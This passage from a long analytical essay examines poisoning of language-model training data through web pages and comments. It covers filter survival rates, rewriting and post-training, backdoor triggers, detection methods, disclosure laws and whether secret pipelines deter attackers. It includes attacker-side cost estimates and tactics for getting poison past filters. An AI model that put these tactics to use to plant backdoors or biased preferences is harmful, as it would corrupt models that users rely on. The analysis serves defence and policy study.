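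This is probably because the comment is a small part of the document. The filters score the whole article, which is perhaps a thousand words long, and better wording in 38 of them can't get an article through if the quality classifier scores it poorly. Comments of this kind also already pass at nearly the natural rate, so there is little left to gain.

Unlike a commenter, the motoring site's owner controls the whole page. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page layout of a tarpit on a blogger's website and filled it with generated nonsense, and 91.9 per cent of the pages survived FineWeb's filters. Changing only the punctuation cut survival to 16.4 per cent, and changing only the density of symbols cut it to zero. C4's rules kept 49.2 per cent of the pages both before and after the symbol change. Knowing the filters could therefore greatly help someone who writes whole pages, but the comment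 experiment suggests that it would be of little help to someone who can only post comments.

The layout experiment measured how sensitive the filters are. The researchers did not refine pages step by step against the filters, as Graf and colleagues did with comments, so an ordinary, well-written page may already do about as well as it can. A fluent review in plain English, for example, has no unusual formatting to correct. If so, the attacker still doesn't know the odds that a page will get through, and therefore how many pages to publish.

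### Rewriting as a filter

A language model that rewrites documents can change the poison itself, whereas a filter can only keep or discard a document. Graf and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting on four kinds of poison, using 257 to 310 documents for each. They inserted the poison into documents that had passed the filters, split the text into paragraphs and asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

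| What the poison contains | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Share of documents where it survived | Documents needed for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that one brand or company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% | 383 |
| A trigger phrase and a harmful answer | The trigger phrase | 6.7% | about 3,700 |
| A trigger phrase and garbled characters | Both | 1.2% | about 21,000 |
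| A trigger phrase and a repetition of the text before it | The exact repetition | 1.0% | 25,000 |

The last column divides 250 by each survival rate. It is only for comparison, because the four attacks may not all require 250 documents.

Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so a claim such as "Citroën is more comfortable than Renault" usually survives it. The paraphrasing model tends to leave out a meaningless phrase because there is nothing to paraphrase. In documents that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the content of the answer survived 70.0 per cent of the time, but the trigger seldom did. A document that lost its trigger could still teach a model something harmful, but it could no longer teach the model to respond to the trigger.

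Rewriting would therefore do the most damage to attacks like the one behind the figure of 250. If the odds multiply, an attacker whose poison survives rewriting 1.2 per cent of the time would need more than 500,000 comments, up from the 6,300 calculated earlier. Hu and colleagues describe a backdoor that might survive rewriting better, because its documents state the link between trigger and behaviour in ordinary prose, and one version is triggered by text common on the intended victims' computers. They did not test this.

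Rewriting also offers less protection if the developer trains on the original pages alongside the rewritten ones, because the trigger phrases remain in the training data. It protects least against the advertiser, whose message is an ordinary opinion.

### What post-training leaves

Poison that gets through every filter can still fade during post-training. In Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, the largest dose of brand comments raised the model's preference for the promoted brand by 19.0 percentage points. After instruction tuning, an early part of post-training in which the model learns to follow requests, 2.6 points remained. The smallest dose, a hundredth of the size, raised the preference by 11.2 points, of which 2.3 remained after tuning.

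The style of the comments also mattered. The most conspicuous version looked like a transcript of a chat with an assistant, and a second labelled the question and the answer. The third had no labels, so it looked most like a person's writing and would be the hardest for a filter to detect. Before instruction tuning, all three shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 points. Afterwards, the unlabelled version had no effect, and the other two still shifted it by 2 to 3 points. Chance probably accounts for part of these remaining effects, because they are small and uneven, and in the 709-million-parameter model the largest dose left less than the middle one.

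Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor, which survived three stages of post-training on clean data better in larger models. With the version triggered by ordinary text, the model with 0.6 billion parameters produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1 per cent of prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. All three models had trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They scored as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks, so a general performance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

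Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Clean post-training examples seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor, whereas a brand preference may affect any answer about cars. Hu and colleagues also used hundreds of thousands of varied documents, while Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair of rivals. Finally, counting one success in 32 tries reveals a weak tendency that a single comparison of two sentences may miss.

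The attacker also does not know how much of the effect will fade. If 85 per cent of it disappears, the attacker might try to compensate with more comments, but beyond some point these may not help. In the experiments, the shift levelled off at about 20 points before post-training, and a hundredfold increase in the dose made almost no difference afterwards.

### What private pipelines may do differently

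All these survival rates come from public pipelines or reconstructions of them, and a company's own filters could be stricter or looser. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives a reason to expect looser ones. The paper reports that, on a sample of Common Crawl text, an English-language filter kept 28.2 per cent of the tokens, a reconstruction of the RefinedWeb corpus's filters kept 13 per cent and DCLM-baseline's full recipe kept 2.1 per cent. The researchers then trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered sample and on filtered versions.

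Small models learned best from filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample once they had trained for long enough, because they could learn something even from poor pages and the filters had left too little text. Extrapolating from far smaller experiments, the researchers estimate that a developer with about 10^30 operations of computing power might do best to train on an entire 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl without filtering it. They judged the models by how well they predicted ordinary text, not by how safely they behaved, and they warn that false content written to look like good text could still do harm.

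Without filters, HALFLIFE's last factor would be 1. The chance of inclusion would rise from 0.13 per cent to 2.4 per cent, and an attacker who wanted 250 comments in the data would have to post about 350 instead of 6,300. Dolma 3's filters thus multiply the number of comments an attacker must post by about 18, which is a useful obstacle but much smaller than the 500-fold gap between the public pipelines in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

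Even a published filtering recipe doesn't give an attacker one dependable survival rate. For DCLM-baseline, Mohri and colleagues report that 2.1 per cent of tokens in pages from before 2023 survive, while Zhang and colleagues report that 0.2 per cent of documents from 2026 crawls do. Both can be right, since they measure different units and periods, but an attacker would have to decide which of two figures that differ tenfold is the better guide to next year's crawl.

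With a private pipeline, the attacker also doesn't know how the text is processed. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their filter thresholds, how much text they rewrite, or whether they keep the originals. They may also randomly drop some of the documents that pass, which would lower every document's odds by the same proportion, or give extra weight to sources they consider good. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove readers' comments before filtering, or apply stricter tests to them. If a developer already removes all comments, a stranger's odds are zero, however many they post. The motoring site's owner would be unaffected, because the recommendations are the main text of the page.

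## What outsiders can learn about a hidden pipeline

The motoring site's owner needs survival rates from public pipelines because there is no way to find out what happened to the page itself. Some evidence is available, but at different times. A server log records a crawler's visit within seconds. Companies publish summaries of their training data when they release a model, or later. Outsiders can test a model for a particular text only once the model is on sale.

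### What a server log records

An entry in a website's server log normally gives the time, the visitor's IP address and user-agent string, the page requested and the server's response code. If the address is on OpenAI's published list, the site's owner can be confident that OpenAI's software received the page. The owner can't tell what happened to the page after that, because OpenAI's filters are private and public filters vary too widely to show how OpenAI's work.

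Site owners can occasionally find hints in their server logs that a crawler has stored a page. HTTP lets a visitor request a page only if it has changed since a given date, and the server can reply that it hasn't. A crawler that makes such a request has kept at least a record of its previous visit, and probably a copy of the page. The request doesn't show whether the page was used for training, and someone who posts a comment beneath another site's article can't see that site's logs.

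### Planted texts

A publisher can mark a page with text that exists nowhere else, such as an invented fact or a random number. If a model released afterwards repeats it, the page or a copy of it probably reached that model.

Suppose the motoring site's owner writes a sentence about a fictional rally car and picks its four-digit racing number at random. A model that wasn't trained on the page has a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing the number. If the owner asks 100 times and accepts any correct answer, the chance of at least one correct guess rises to about 1 per cent, so the owner should fix the number of attempts in advance.

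A more sensitive test doesn't need the model to recite anything. The owner writes 1,000 versions of the sentence with different numbers, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the rest private. After the model is released, the owner compares the probabilities it gives to all 1,000. If the page never reached the training data, the published version has only a one-in-1,000 chance of ranking first. However, the test requires access to those probabilities, and commercial chatbots generally return only the text of an answer.

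The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues give a rough idea of how many copies of a mark must be in the training data for outsiders to detect it. Anyone who knew the trigger phrase could have detected 250 poisoned documents but not 100, and only before post-training, which all commercial chatbots go through. A publisher with one marked page will therefore probably see no sign of it in a commercial model, even if the developer trained on the page.

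Rewriting is another obstacle because it tends to preserve claims but drop meaningless phrases. An invented fact in an ordinary sentence is therefore probably a better marker than a string of random characters.

A negative result is hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner marks 20 pages, all of them enter the training data, and the model has a 5 per cent chance of recalling each mark. There is still a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that it recalls none of the marks.

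### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, without planting anything beforehand. Models tend to predict text they trained on better than similar text they didn't. But any model can easily predict a stock phrase, so it is hard to tell how much of a text's predictability comes from training on it.

According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), Shokri and colleagues, who introduced membership inference, trained imitation models with and without a particular record and compared their outputs. LiRA, one of the strongest versions of the method, relies on many such reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper tested LiRA on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters,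 using more than 20 billion tokens from C4.

The attack worked, but not well. Researchers score such tests by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In practical settings, Hayes and colleagues got an AUC below 0.7, so the test would score the outside text higher in more than three out of ten such pairs.

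A result this weak should barely change anyone's mind about a single page. Suppose the motoring site's owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the page was included, and uses a test that flags 60 per cent of included pages and 30 per cent of the others. (These rates are invented, but they correspond to an AUC of about 0.65.) Of 1,000 such pages, the test would flag 60 of the 100 that were included and 270 of the 900 that were not, so a flagged page would have about an 18 per cent chance of having been included.

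Outsiders could not run even this test on a large commercial model. They would have to train many reference models on similar data at a similar scale, and OpenAI reports at least 500 times as much text for GPT-5.5 as Hayes and colleagues drew from C4. Weaker methods don't need reference models, but Hayes and colleagues describe them as brittle, with success rates close to arbitrary. Individual texts are also harder to detect in larger models, because these train on more data and go over it fewer times. Recent methods therefore combine the weak signals from many texts to decide whether a whole dataset was used. These methods might help a newspaper with 100,000 articles, but not the owner of one motoring page.

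### Extraction of memorised text

In extraction, a tester supplies the opening of a text, gets the model to continue it, and compares the result with the original. A long word-for-word match is much stronger evidence that the model trained on the text, because a model doesn't reproduce pages of a novel by chance.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports such tests on 14 books and four commercial models. The researchers repeatedly prompted each model to continue, which typically cost less than a dollar for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They extracted the most text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models often produced near-verbatim text from the first chapter and then diverged from the book. The researchers consider their results a loose lower bound on how much of these books the models had memorised, and decline to rank the models by them. They note that results are hard to reproduce because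 commercial services change over time.

So extraction works on at least some commercial models, for some texts. Famous books are unusually easy to extract because the web has many copies and quotations of them. Cui and colleagues found that commercial models had memorised about 15 per cent of the website sentences they tested. That figure is a better guide to ordinary pages, but not to a page that nobody has quoted. Extraction also doesn't show which route a text took into the training data, since Common Crawl or another site may hold the same text.

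### What a tokenizer gives away

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens. Developers commonly build its vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text. The order of these joins therefore contains information about the sample, and some developers publish that order.

Suppose the tokenizer's sample contained only English prose and computer code. In every 1,000 pairs, a pair of letters, A, occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in code, while a pair of symbols, B, occurs 10 times in English and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer joined A before B, then A must have been at least as common overall. With *e* as the English share:

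30*e* + 5(1 − *e*) ≥ 10*e* + 40(1 − *e*)

This gives *e* ≥ 35/55, so at least 64 per cent of the sample was English. A real vocabulary has many thousands of joins, and each one narrows the range of possible mixtures.

The method can work on a large commercial model if its developer publishes the tokenizer, because it doesn't require running the model. But it reveals the mixture of data in the sample used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's training data, and a developer can use the same tokenizer for several models. It would not reveal the motoring page, because one page has almost no influence on which pairs are most common. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* proposes testing tokenizers, instead of models, for signs of particular data. Because single pages have so little influence, this approach is also more promising for large collections.

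### What EU law makes companies publish

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data using the European Commission's template. They must name their crawlers, give the months in which collection began and ended, and list the top 10 per cent of crawled domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms must list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

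A company must identify any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its kind, measured after filtering. It doesn't have to disclose the exact mixture of sources or how it curated them, details the Commission treats as commercially sensitive.

The table compares answers from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The grades, from A+ to F, come from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which tracks the summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method.

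| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Link to a general list of Google's crawlers |
| Collection period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Not given; knowledge cut-off of January 2025 instead |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, without dates | Common Crawl, without dates, and unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | No names, only sectors such as education and law |
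| Most-crawled domains | Types of site, no names | Types of site, and endings such as .com | No names, only sectors |
| AIAL's grade for transparency | C+ | C | C+ |
| AIAL's grade for usefulness | D+ | D+ | C |

OpenAI gives a start date of March 2013, but its crawler cannot have fetched anything then because the company was founded in December 2015. Some of the pages may come from an older collection, or the date may refer to when the pages were published. Either explanation would weaken the 2018 start date in OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 as evidence that the company was crawling for years before it announced GPTBot.

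The missing domain names matter most to publishers. In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no company had listed the sites it crawled. A complete list would contain about 3.3 million names if the developer's crawl covered as many domains as Common Crawl's did in August 2026. A large forum would probably be among them, but a site with a few dozen motoring reviews could easily fall outside the top 10 per cent.

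Most companies that named Common Crawl also did not say which monthly crawls they had used. The motoring site's owner can look up which crawls contain the page, but cannot compare them with a list of the crawls OpenAI used. AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the public data section of OpenAI's earlier summary for GPT-5.5 a usefulness score of 7.7 per cent and objects, among other things, to the lack of collection dates.

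OpenAI names Common Crawl under large public datasets, so if it applied the 3 per cent rule correctly, more than a trivial amount of the archive's text passed its filters. But the 3 per cent is a share of the public datasets only, and those could be a small part of the training data.

By 2 December 2026, AIAL had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that, on its preliminary reading, lacked a required one. The 46 included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The highest grades went to smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Maynard, who compares summaries on a personal website, describes the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus model as built from public datasets without a crawler of its own.

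The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq reports that the office sent requests to more than 30 companies without detailed summaries. The office can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It checks whether companies have filled in the template properly, but will not investigate whether a model was trained on a particular work.

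The Commission also recommends that companies tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a given domain and used its content for training. This would answer the motoring site owner's question more directly than any test of a model. The arrangement is voluntary, though, and it would be equally useful to attackers, who could make the same request because they normally own the copyright in what they write.

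### California's law and the courts

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. According to LawAI, the descriptions must cover the data's general sources, approximate size and relation to the system's purpose. The law applies to more than the largest model developers, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify other companies' models to check whether the law covers them.

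OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the size of its datasets at "trillions of tokens" and lists broadly the same kinds of source as the company's EU summaries. It adds little to what those summaries disclose about the web data.

An illustrator might learn from a summary required by California's law which dataset to check and when a developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises the law for ignoring how developers filter dangerous material out of their data, which is also what an attacker would most like to know.

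Supporters of such laws have compared them to nutrition labels, an analogy that *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces partly to academic campaigners. None of these disclosures would identify a specific web page, just as a food label that lists wheat doesn't identify the field where it grew.

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. A federal judge refused a temporary block on 4 March 2026, as PPC Land reported. xAI's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and by 28 November the court had published no decision, according to Popular AI.

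Lawsuits over training data can reveal more, because American courts can order a company to hand over internal records. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude. AIAL looked for matching information in Anthropic's public summary and found nothing about the domains Anthropic had scraped. The complaint is only an allegation. Internal crawl records would be evidence of what Anthropic collected, but a company can ask the court to keep them confidential, and they would cover only the sites in dispute. A small publisher is unlikely to learn anything from such a case, except perhaps years later.

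### Model cards and technical reports

Developers also describe their data voluntarily in the model cards and technical reports that accompany a release, but commercial developers have revealed little this way. The Claude 4 system card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists much the same kinds of sources as Anthropic's EU summaries, including public web data up to March 2025.

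Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, published before the summaries in the table appeared, criticizes OpenAI's account of GPT-5's training data and Google's of Gemini 3's as far less detailed than the EU template requires. Outsiders can search open corpora such as Dolma 3 and FineWeb, however, and answer in an afternoon questions about training data that no amount of prompting would settle for GPT-6 Astra.

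### When a new model knows a made-up fact

Suppose GPTBot fetches the motoring page in March, and OpenAI releases a model in September that correctly gives the fictional rally car's racing number. The chance of guessing the number is one in 10,000, so the answer probably isn't a guess. But the owner can't tell whether it came from GPTBot's copy, because the number could have reached the model another way.

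| Possible source of the number | How the owner could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot looked up the page while answering | Switch off web search and repeat the question; change the number on the page and see whether the answer changes | The owner has to trust that search is really off |
| Common Crawl | Look up the page in the public index | The company may not have used that month's crawl |
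| A copy on another website | Search for the sentence, on the live web and in archived pages | A copy may have vanished or be behind a login |
| A data supplier or a licence | Check the log for unexplained visitors, and review any agreements to license the text | OpenAI does not name its private suppliers |
| A user's chat | None | Somebody may have pasted the page into ChatGPT |
| Text that an older model wrote | Put the same question to older models | The company may have used an internal model |

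The number could also have come from users' chats, which OpenAI may train on depending on the users' settings, or from synthetic data. OpenAI states in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If one of those models had learned the number, the number could have appeared in the text it generated for training GPT-6 Astra.

Live search is the most likely explanation, because it can bring a page into an answer within minutes, and it is also the easiest to test. If the number still appears in answers with search off, the next step is to check Common Crawl. A page missing from every crawl cannot have reached OpenAI through the archive, although a copy on another site could have.

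The owner could have avoided most of this work by giving each visitor a different racing number, much as Seiden and colleagues did with their fictional people. GPTBot might have received 4817, CCBot 2093 and everybody else 6650. An answer of 2093 from the model would then point to Common Crawl. If the model answered 6650, the source would be a copy, a supplier, a user or some other ordinary visitor.

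An answer of 4817 would show that the number came through OpenAI's own crawl. The owner would still have to rule out live search, because OpenAI may use one crawl for both search and training. If every visitor received the same number, the owner cannot find out after the model's release which crawl it came through.

### What an attacker, an auditor and a publisher can know

An attacker can test for poisoning more easily than anyone else, because the attacker knows what to look for. Someone who planted a backdoor can enter its trigger and see whether the model responds as planned. If it does, that is strong evidence that the poison was in the training data, since few unpoisoned models would respond to a random phrase in that way. The advertiser has a harder task. If a new model recommends Citroën more often than its predecessor did, the reason could be the motoring page, other reviews or a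 change in post-training. Comparing many brands would help, but one page's influence would probably be too small to detect.

An attacker learns very little from a failed test. The crawler may have missed the page, the filters may have rejected it, or post-training may have erased its effect, and each cause would require a different change to the next attempt. The attacker also gets only one result per model, often after a long delay. GPTBot's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended in May 2026, at least three months before the model's release in Europe on 3 September.

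An independent auditor starts without the trigger, the page's address or a list of suspects. They can read the training summaries, which mostly describe categories of data, and search public corpora and Common Crawl. If a commercial model was trained partly on private data, they can test it for behaviour that others have reported but cannot search for the source. The AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate models itself. But it would have to look for poison specifically, because its work on the training summaries concerns disclosure and copyright.

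A publisher can know for certain which pages Common Crawl stored and, if operators publish their crawlers' addresses, which declared crawlers visited. By serving each crawler a different random number, a publisher may also be able to show that a model learned something from the site, and by which route. None of these methods can prove that a company did not train on a page, since a model can train on a text and never repeat any of it.

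## Whether secrecy works as a defence

OpenAI did not explain in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) how it had built the model's dataset, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. It did not mention poisoning, although "safety implications" could include it. Commercial reasons also appear in more recent documents. Anthropic refers to "a proprietary mix", and the European Commission treats the exact mixture of sources as commercially sensitive. Lawsuits such as Reddit's against Anthropic give companies another reason to say little about where their text came from.

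Secrecy that a company adopts for commercial reasons might still protect it from poisoning. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. To get enough poison into a developer's training data, an attacker must know the developer's sources and filters.
2. Attackers do not know them.
3. Attackers cannot find them out cheaply.

If all three are true, an outsider such as the motoring site's owner can succeed only by luck.

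### What an attacker has to know

Knowing a developer's sources helps an attacker, whose main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all. In its October 2025 post about the experiments by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic argued that attackers are limited less by how many documents they can insert than by access to pages that will end up in a training set. It added that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page bigger. A source list might provide such a guarantee. If the motoring site's owner learned that OpenAI took every post on a particular car forum without filtering, a few long posts there might be more effective than hundreds of pages on the owner's own site.

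Knowing which filters a developer uses also helps an attacker, because one pipeline may remove almost all the pages that another would keep. Zhang and colleagues tested tarpit pages that they had rebuilt and filled with nonsense. In the original layout, 91.9 per cent of the pages survived FineWeb's filters and none survived DCLM-baseline's. When the researchers shortened the paragraphs, 4.4 per cent survived DCLM-baseline's filters, but only 0.3 per cent survived FineWeb's.

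Work on image classifiers also suggests that attackers do worse when they don't know the details of a defence. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), researchers looked for the best attack on their own defence and found that the attacker should retrain a copy of the model with exactly the same defence and settings, which an attacker who doesn't know the settings can't do.

However, an attacker who doesn't know which filters a developer uses can compensate by publishing more pages. An attacker who wanted 250 of the nonsense pages to survive, and knew that the target used FineWeb's filters, would need to publish 272 pages in the original layout. Without knowing the pipeline, the attacker could publish those 272 and another 5,682 with shorter paragraphs, which is enough for 250 to survive DCLM-baseline's filters. About 1,150 of the combined 5,954 pages would also pass C4's rules.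 Not knowing which of the three pipelines the developer used would therefore multiply the number of pages needed by about 22.

An attacker who generates their own pages would mainly need more computing time to produce 22 times as many. Because Common Crawl limits the lowest-ranked domains to 1,000 addresses each, the attacker would also need at least six domains, which is a minor inconvenience. The same increase would be much harder for someone who posts comments on other people's sites, because every extra comment gives moderators another chance to notice.

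How much an attacker gains from knowing the pipeline also depends on the poison. Nonsense has to be laid out carefully to get through, but fluent praise for Citroën doesn't. For code, the one public pipeline that Zhang and colleagues tested let nearly everything through, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by studying it.

A 22-fold increase in the attacker's work is worth having, but it shows only that knowing the pipeline saves an attacker effort, not that the attacker needs to know it. Secrecy therefore makes some attacks harder without preventing them.

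### What is already public

AI companies keep most details of how they process web pages private. Graf and colleagues caution that the crawlers of major AI companies may differ from Common Crawl in scope, frequency and filtering, so measurements on public data may not carry over. For an attacker who posts comments, the developer's undisclosed choice of whether to strip out comments before filtering could matter more than any threshold in the filters.

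But attackers have some public information to work from. OpenAI and Anthropic name their crawlers and list Common Crawl as a source, and published recipes such as Dolma 3's show which kinds of filter developers find useful, though a company may set its own thresholds.

Secrecy also protects a developer less when the attacker doesn't mind whose model the poison reaches. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that any one developer keeps readers' comments. An attacker who wants to reach OpenAI can't improve on that chance by posting more comments. But an attacker who would be happy to reach any of five developers has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one of them keeps comments, assuming the five decide independently. If they all copied the same published recipe, they would probably all make the same choice.

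### The price of finding out

The premise that attackers can't easily learn about the pipeline is the strongest of the three. An attacker gets only one result per model, often months later, and a failure doesn't reveal its cause. At that rate, working out a company's filters by trial and error would take years, and the company might change them in the meantime.

An attacker could try to speed this up by running several tests at once. The motoring site's owner might publish ten layouts of a page, each with its own invented fact, and check which facts the next model reproduces. But a model seldom reproduces a fact that appeared only a few times in its training data. If detecting each fact took 250 surviving documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor, the test would need 2,500 across the ten layouts. That would make the test larger than the attack it was meant to prepare, and post-training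 might still hide the result.

This premise is weak because attackers don't have to find out the details themselves. A filter list might leak through a former employee, a data supplier or a court document, and attackers could then easily copy it. How much a leak would damage the developer depends on whether the developer can change what leaked.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and open design

Cryptographers faced a similar question in the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire*, Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883) set out six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that the correspondents could remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked. Kerckhoffs objected to relying on the secrecy of the system's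 material part, such as its tables, code dictionaries or machines, but the key would stay secret.

Kerckhoffs's principle now usually means that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. After Kerckhoffs, the mathematician Claude Shannon expressed much the same idea in the maxim that one should assume the enemy knows the system. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* contrasts both with "security through obscurity", which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works.

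Kerckhoffs argued that a secret system known to too many people could be exposed in any military engagement that one of them took part in, even if no junior staff took bribes. A data pipeline has the same weakness, because engineers, contractors and suppliers each know some of it, and they change jobs.

Kerckhoffs also rejected an argument that a developer might make now, that secrecy needs to last only a short time. Some officers believed that a cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours, because wartime orders soon lose their importance. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, and that an enemy who works out one message can instantly read every later one in the same key. Similarly, an attacker who learns a developer's filter rules while preparing to poison one model can use them against every later model until the developer changes them.

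Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), excerpted in *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017), the slides for a computer security course. Under their principle of open design, a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

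The point about distribution hardly applies to a training pipeline, which a company runs on its own machines and never distributes. The best case for secrecy is in a footnote to the same passage. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people used to military security generally accept that a mechanism must work even when attackers understand it. Some of them would still keep the design secret, because an attack can then take considerably more resources and, above all, carry more risk for the attacker. On this view, a developer may hide its filters as an extra precaution if it also has defences that would work without secrecy.

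Researchers who test defences against poisoning usually assume a well-informed attacker for the same reason. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) lists four things such an attacker might know: the training data, the data features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. It assumes an attacker who knows at least part of each. An outsider who wants to poison GPT-6 Astra knows very little about any of them, so a defence that passed this kind of test should do at least as well against the outsider.

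### Secrets that work like keys

A good key is easy to replace, and there are so many possible keys that knowing the method doesn't help anyone guess the right one. The table lists five things a developer could keep secret about its pipeline and how easily it could replace each one after a leak.

| Secret | What an attacker could do with it | How the developer could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler's name and addresses | Send the crawler a page that nobody else sees | Easily, but site owners would no longer recognise the crawler |
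| List of sources | Post where text is most likely to be included | Hardly at all, because the best sources have no equivalents |
| Filter rules | Test pages before publishing them | Partly, but new rules change the text that the model learns from |
| Timing of visits | Make a short-lived edit just before the crawler arrives | Cheaply, with a new random order for each crawl |
| Unannounced checks | Recognise the second visitor and send it the harmless page | Cheaply for the choice of pages, less cheaply for the addresses |

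A leaked source list would stay useful to attackers for years. Developers cannot replace Wikipedia or Common Crawl with an equivalent, and dropping a popular forum would mean losing its text. Developers that sell in the EU already have to disclose some of their sources.

Filter rules are easier to change, but keeping them secret gives little protection. Suppose a developer chose at random between the recipes for C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline before each crawl. With only three options, an attacker who knew all the recipes but not the choice could publish the 5,954 nonsense pages and get 250 through whichever one the developer picked. Varying the recipe would also hurt the developer, because the three keep very different amounts of text and a model's quality depends on what they keep.

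A larger set of possibilities might make a defence harder to anticipate. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) describes a defence that protects image models partly by adding random noise to their training images. For one type of noise, an image with *p* pixels has 2^*p* possible patterns, so even an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. The researchers argued that an attacker who knew the method still couldn't prepare for them all.

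That number may exaggerate the protection, since an attacker might need only poison that works under most patterns. The same researchers noted that earlier attackers had defeated random cropping and flipping of images by including altered copies when they designed the poison. Discarding documents at random, a simple equivalent for text, protects even less. If a developer threw away half of everything that passed its filters, the attacker would only have to publish twice as much.

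Timing and unannounced checks are the defences most like cryptographic keys, because part of each can stay secret even when the method is public. If Wikipedia announced that it copies its articles in random order, a vandal still wouldn't know when the software would reach a particular article. A developer could also announce that it refetches one page in 100 from unpublished IP addresses. A site's owner would know the method but not which pages the developer had picked, and the developer could pick a new sample for each crawl. Announcing the checks might even discourage some attackers, much as people are more likely to buy a train ticket if they know that inspectors may check.

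The addresses are harder to keep secret than the sample. If a site's owner keeps seeing an unfamiliar network request the same pages as GPTBot a few days later, they may guess its purpose and send it the ordinary review. The developer can move to other addresses, but will have to do so repeatedly. Kerckhoffs thought a cipher must let its users change keys at will, but he called this a deceptive advantage because an army can't count on being able to do it through all the mishaps of a long campaign.

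Some defences work even if attackers know about them. An attacker who knows that a developer strips out readers' comments still can't get a comment into the training data. Graf and colleagues suggest another such defence, in which developers would flag pages where people can post without an account, or give them less weight. An attacker who knew this rule could open accounts on other sites, but that takes more work and leaves more traces.

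Most text filters are weaker because they accept any page that no rule rejects. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite for computer systems, where nobody gets access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a rule that grants permission locks out a legitimate user and is soon noticed, while a mistake in a rule that forbids something can let people in without anyone noticing. A developer could follow this advice by training only on approved sites, but it would lose much of the text that makes the web worth crawling. It would also have to keep checking the approved sites, because they could change hands.

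### The advantage of moving last

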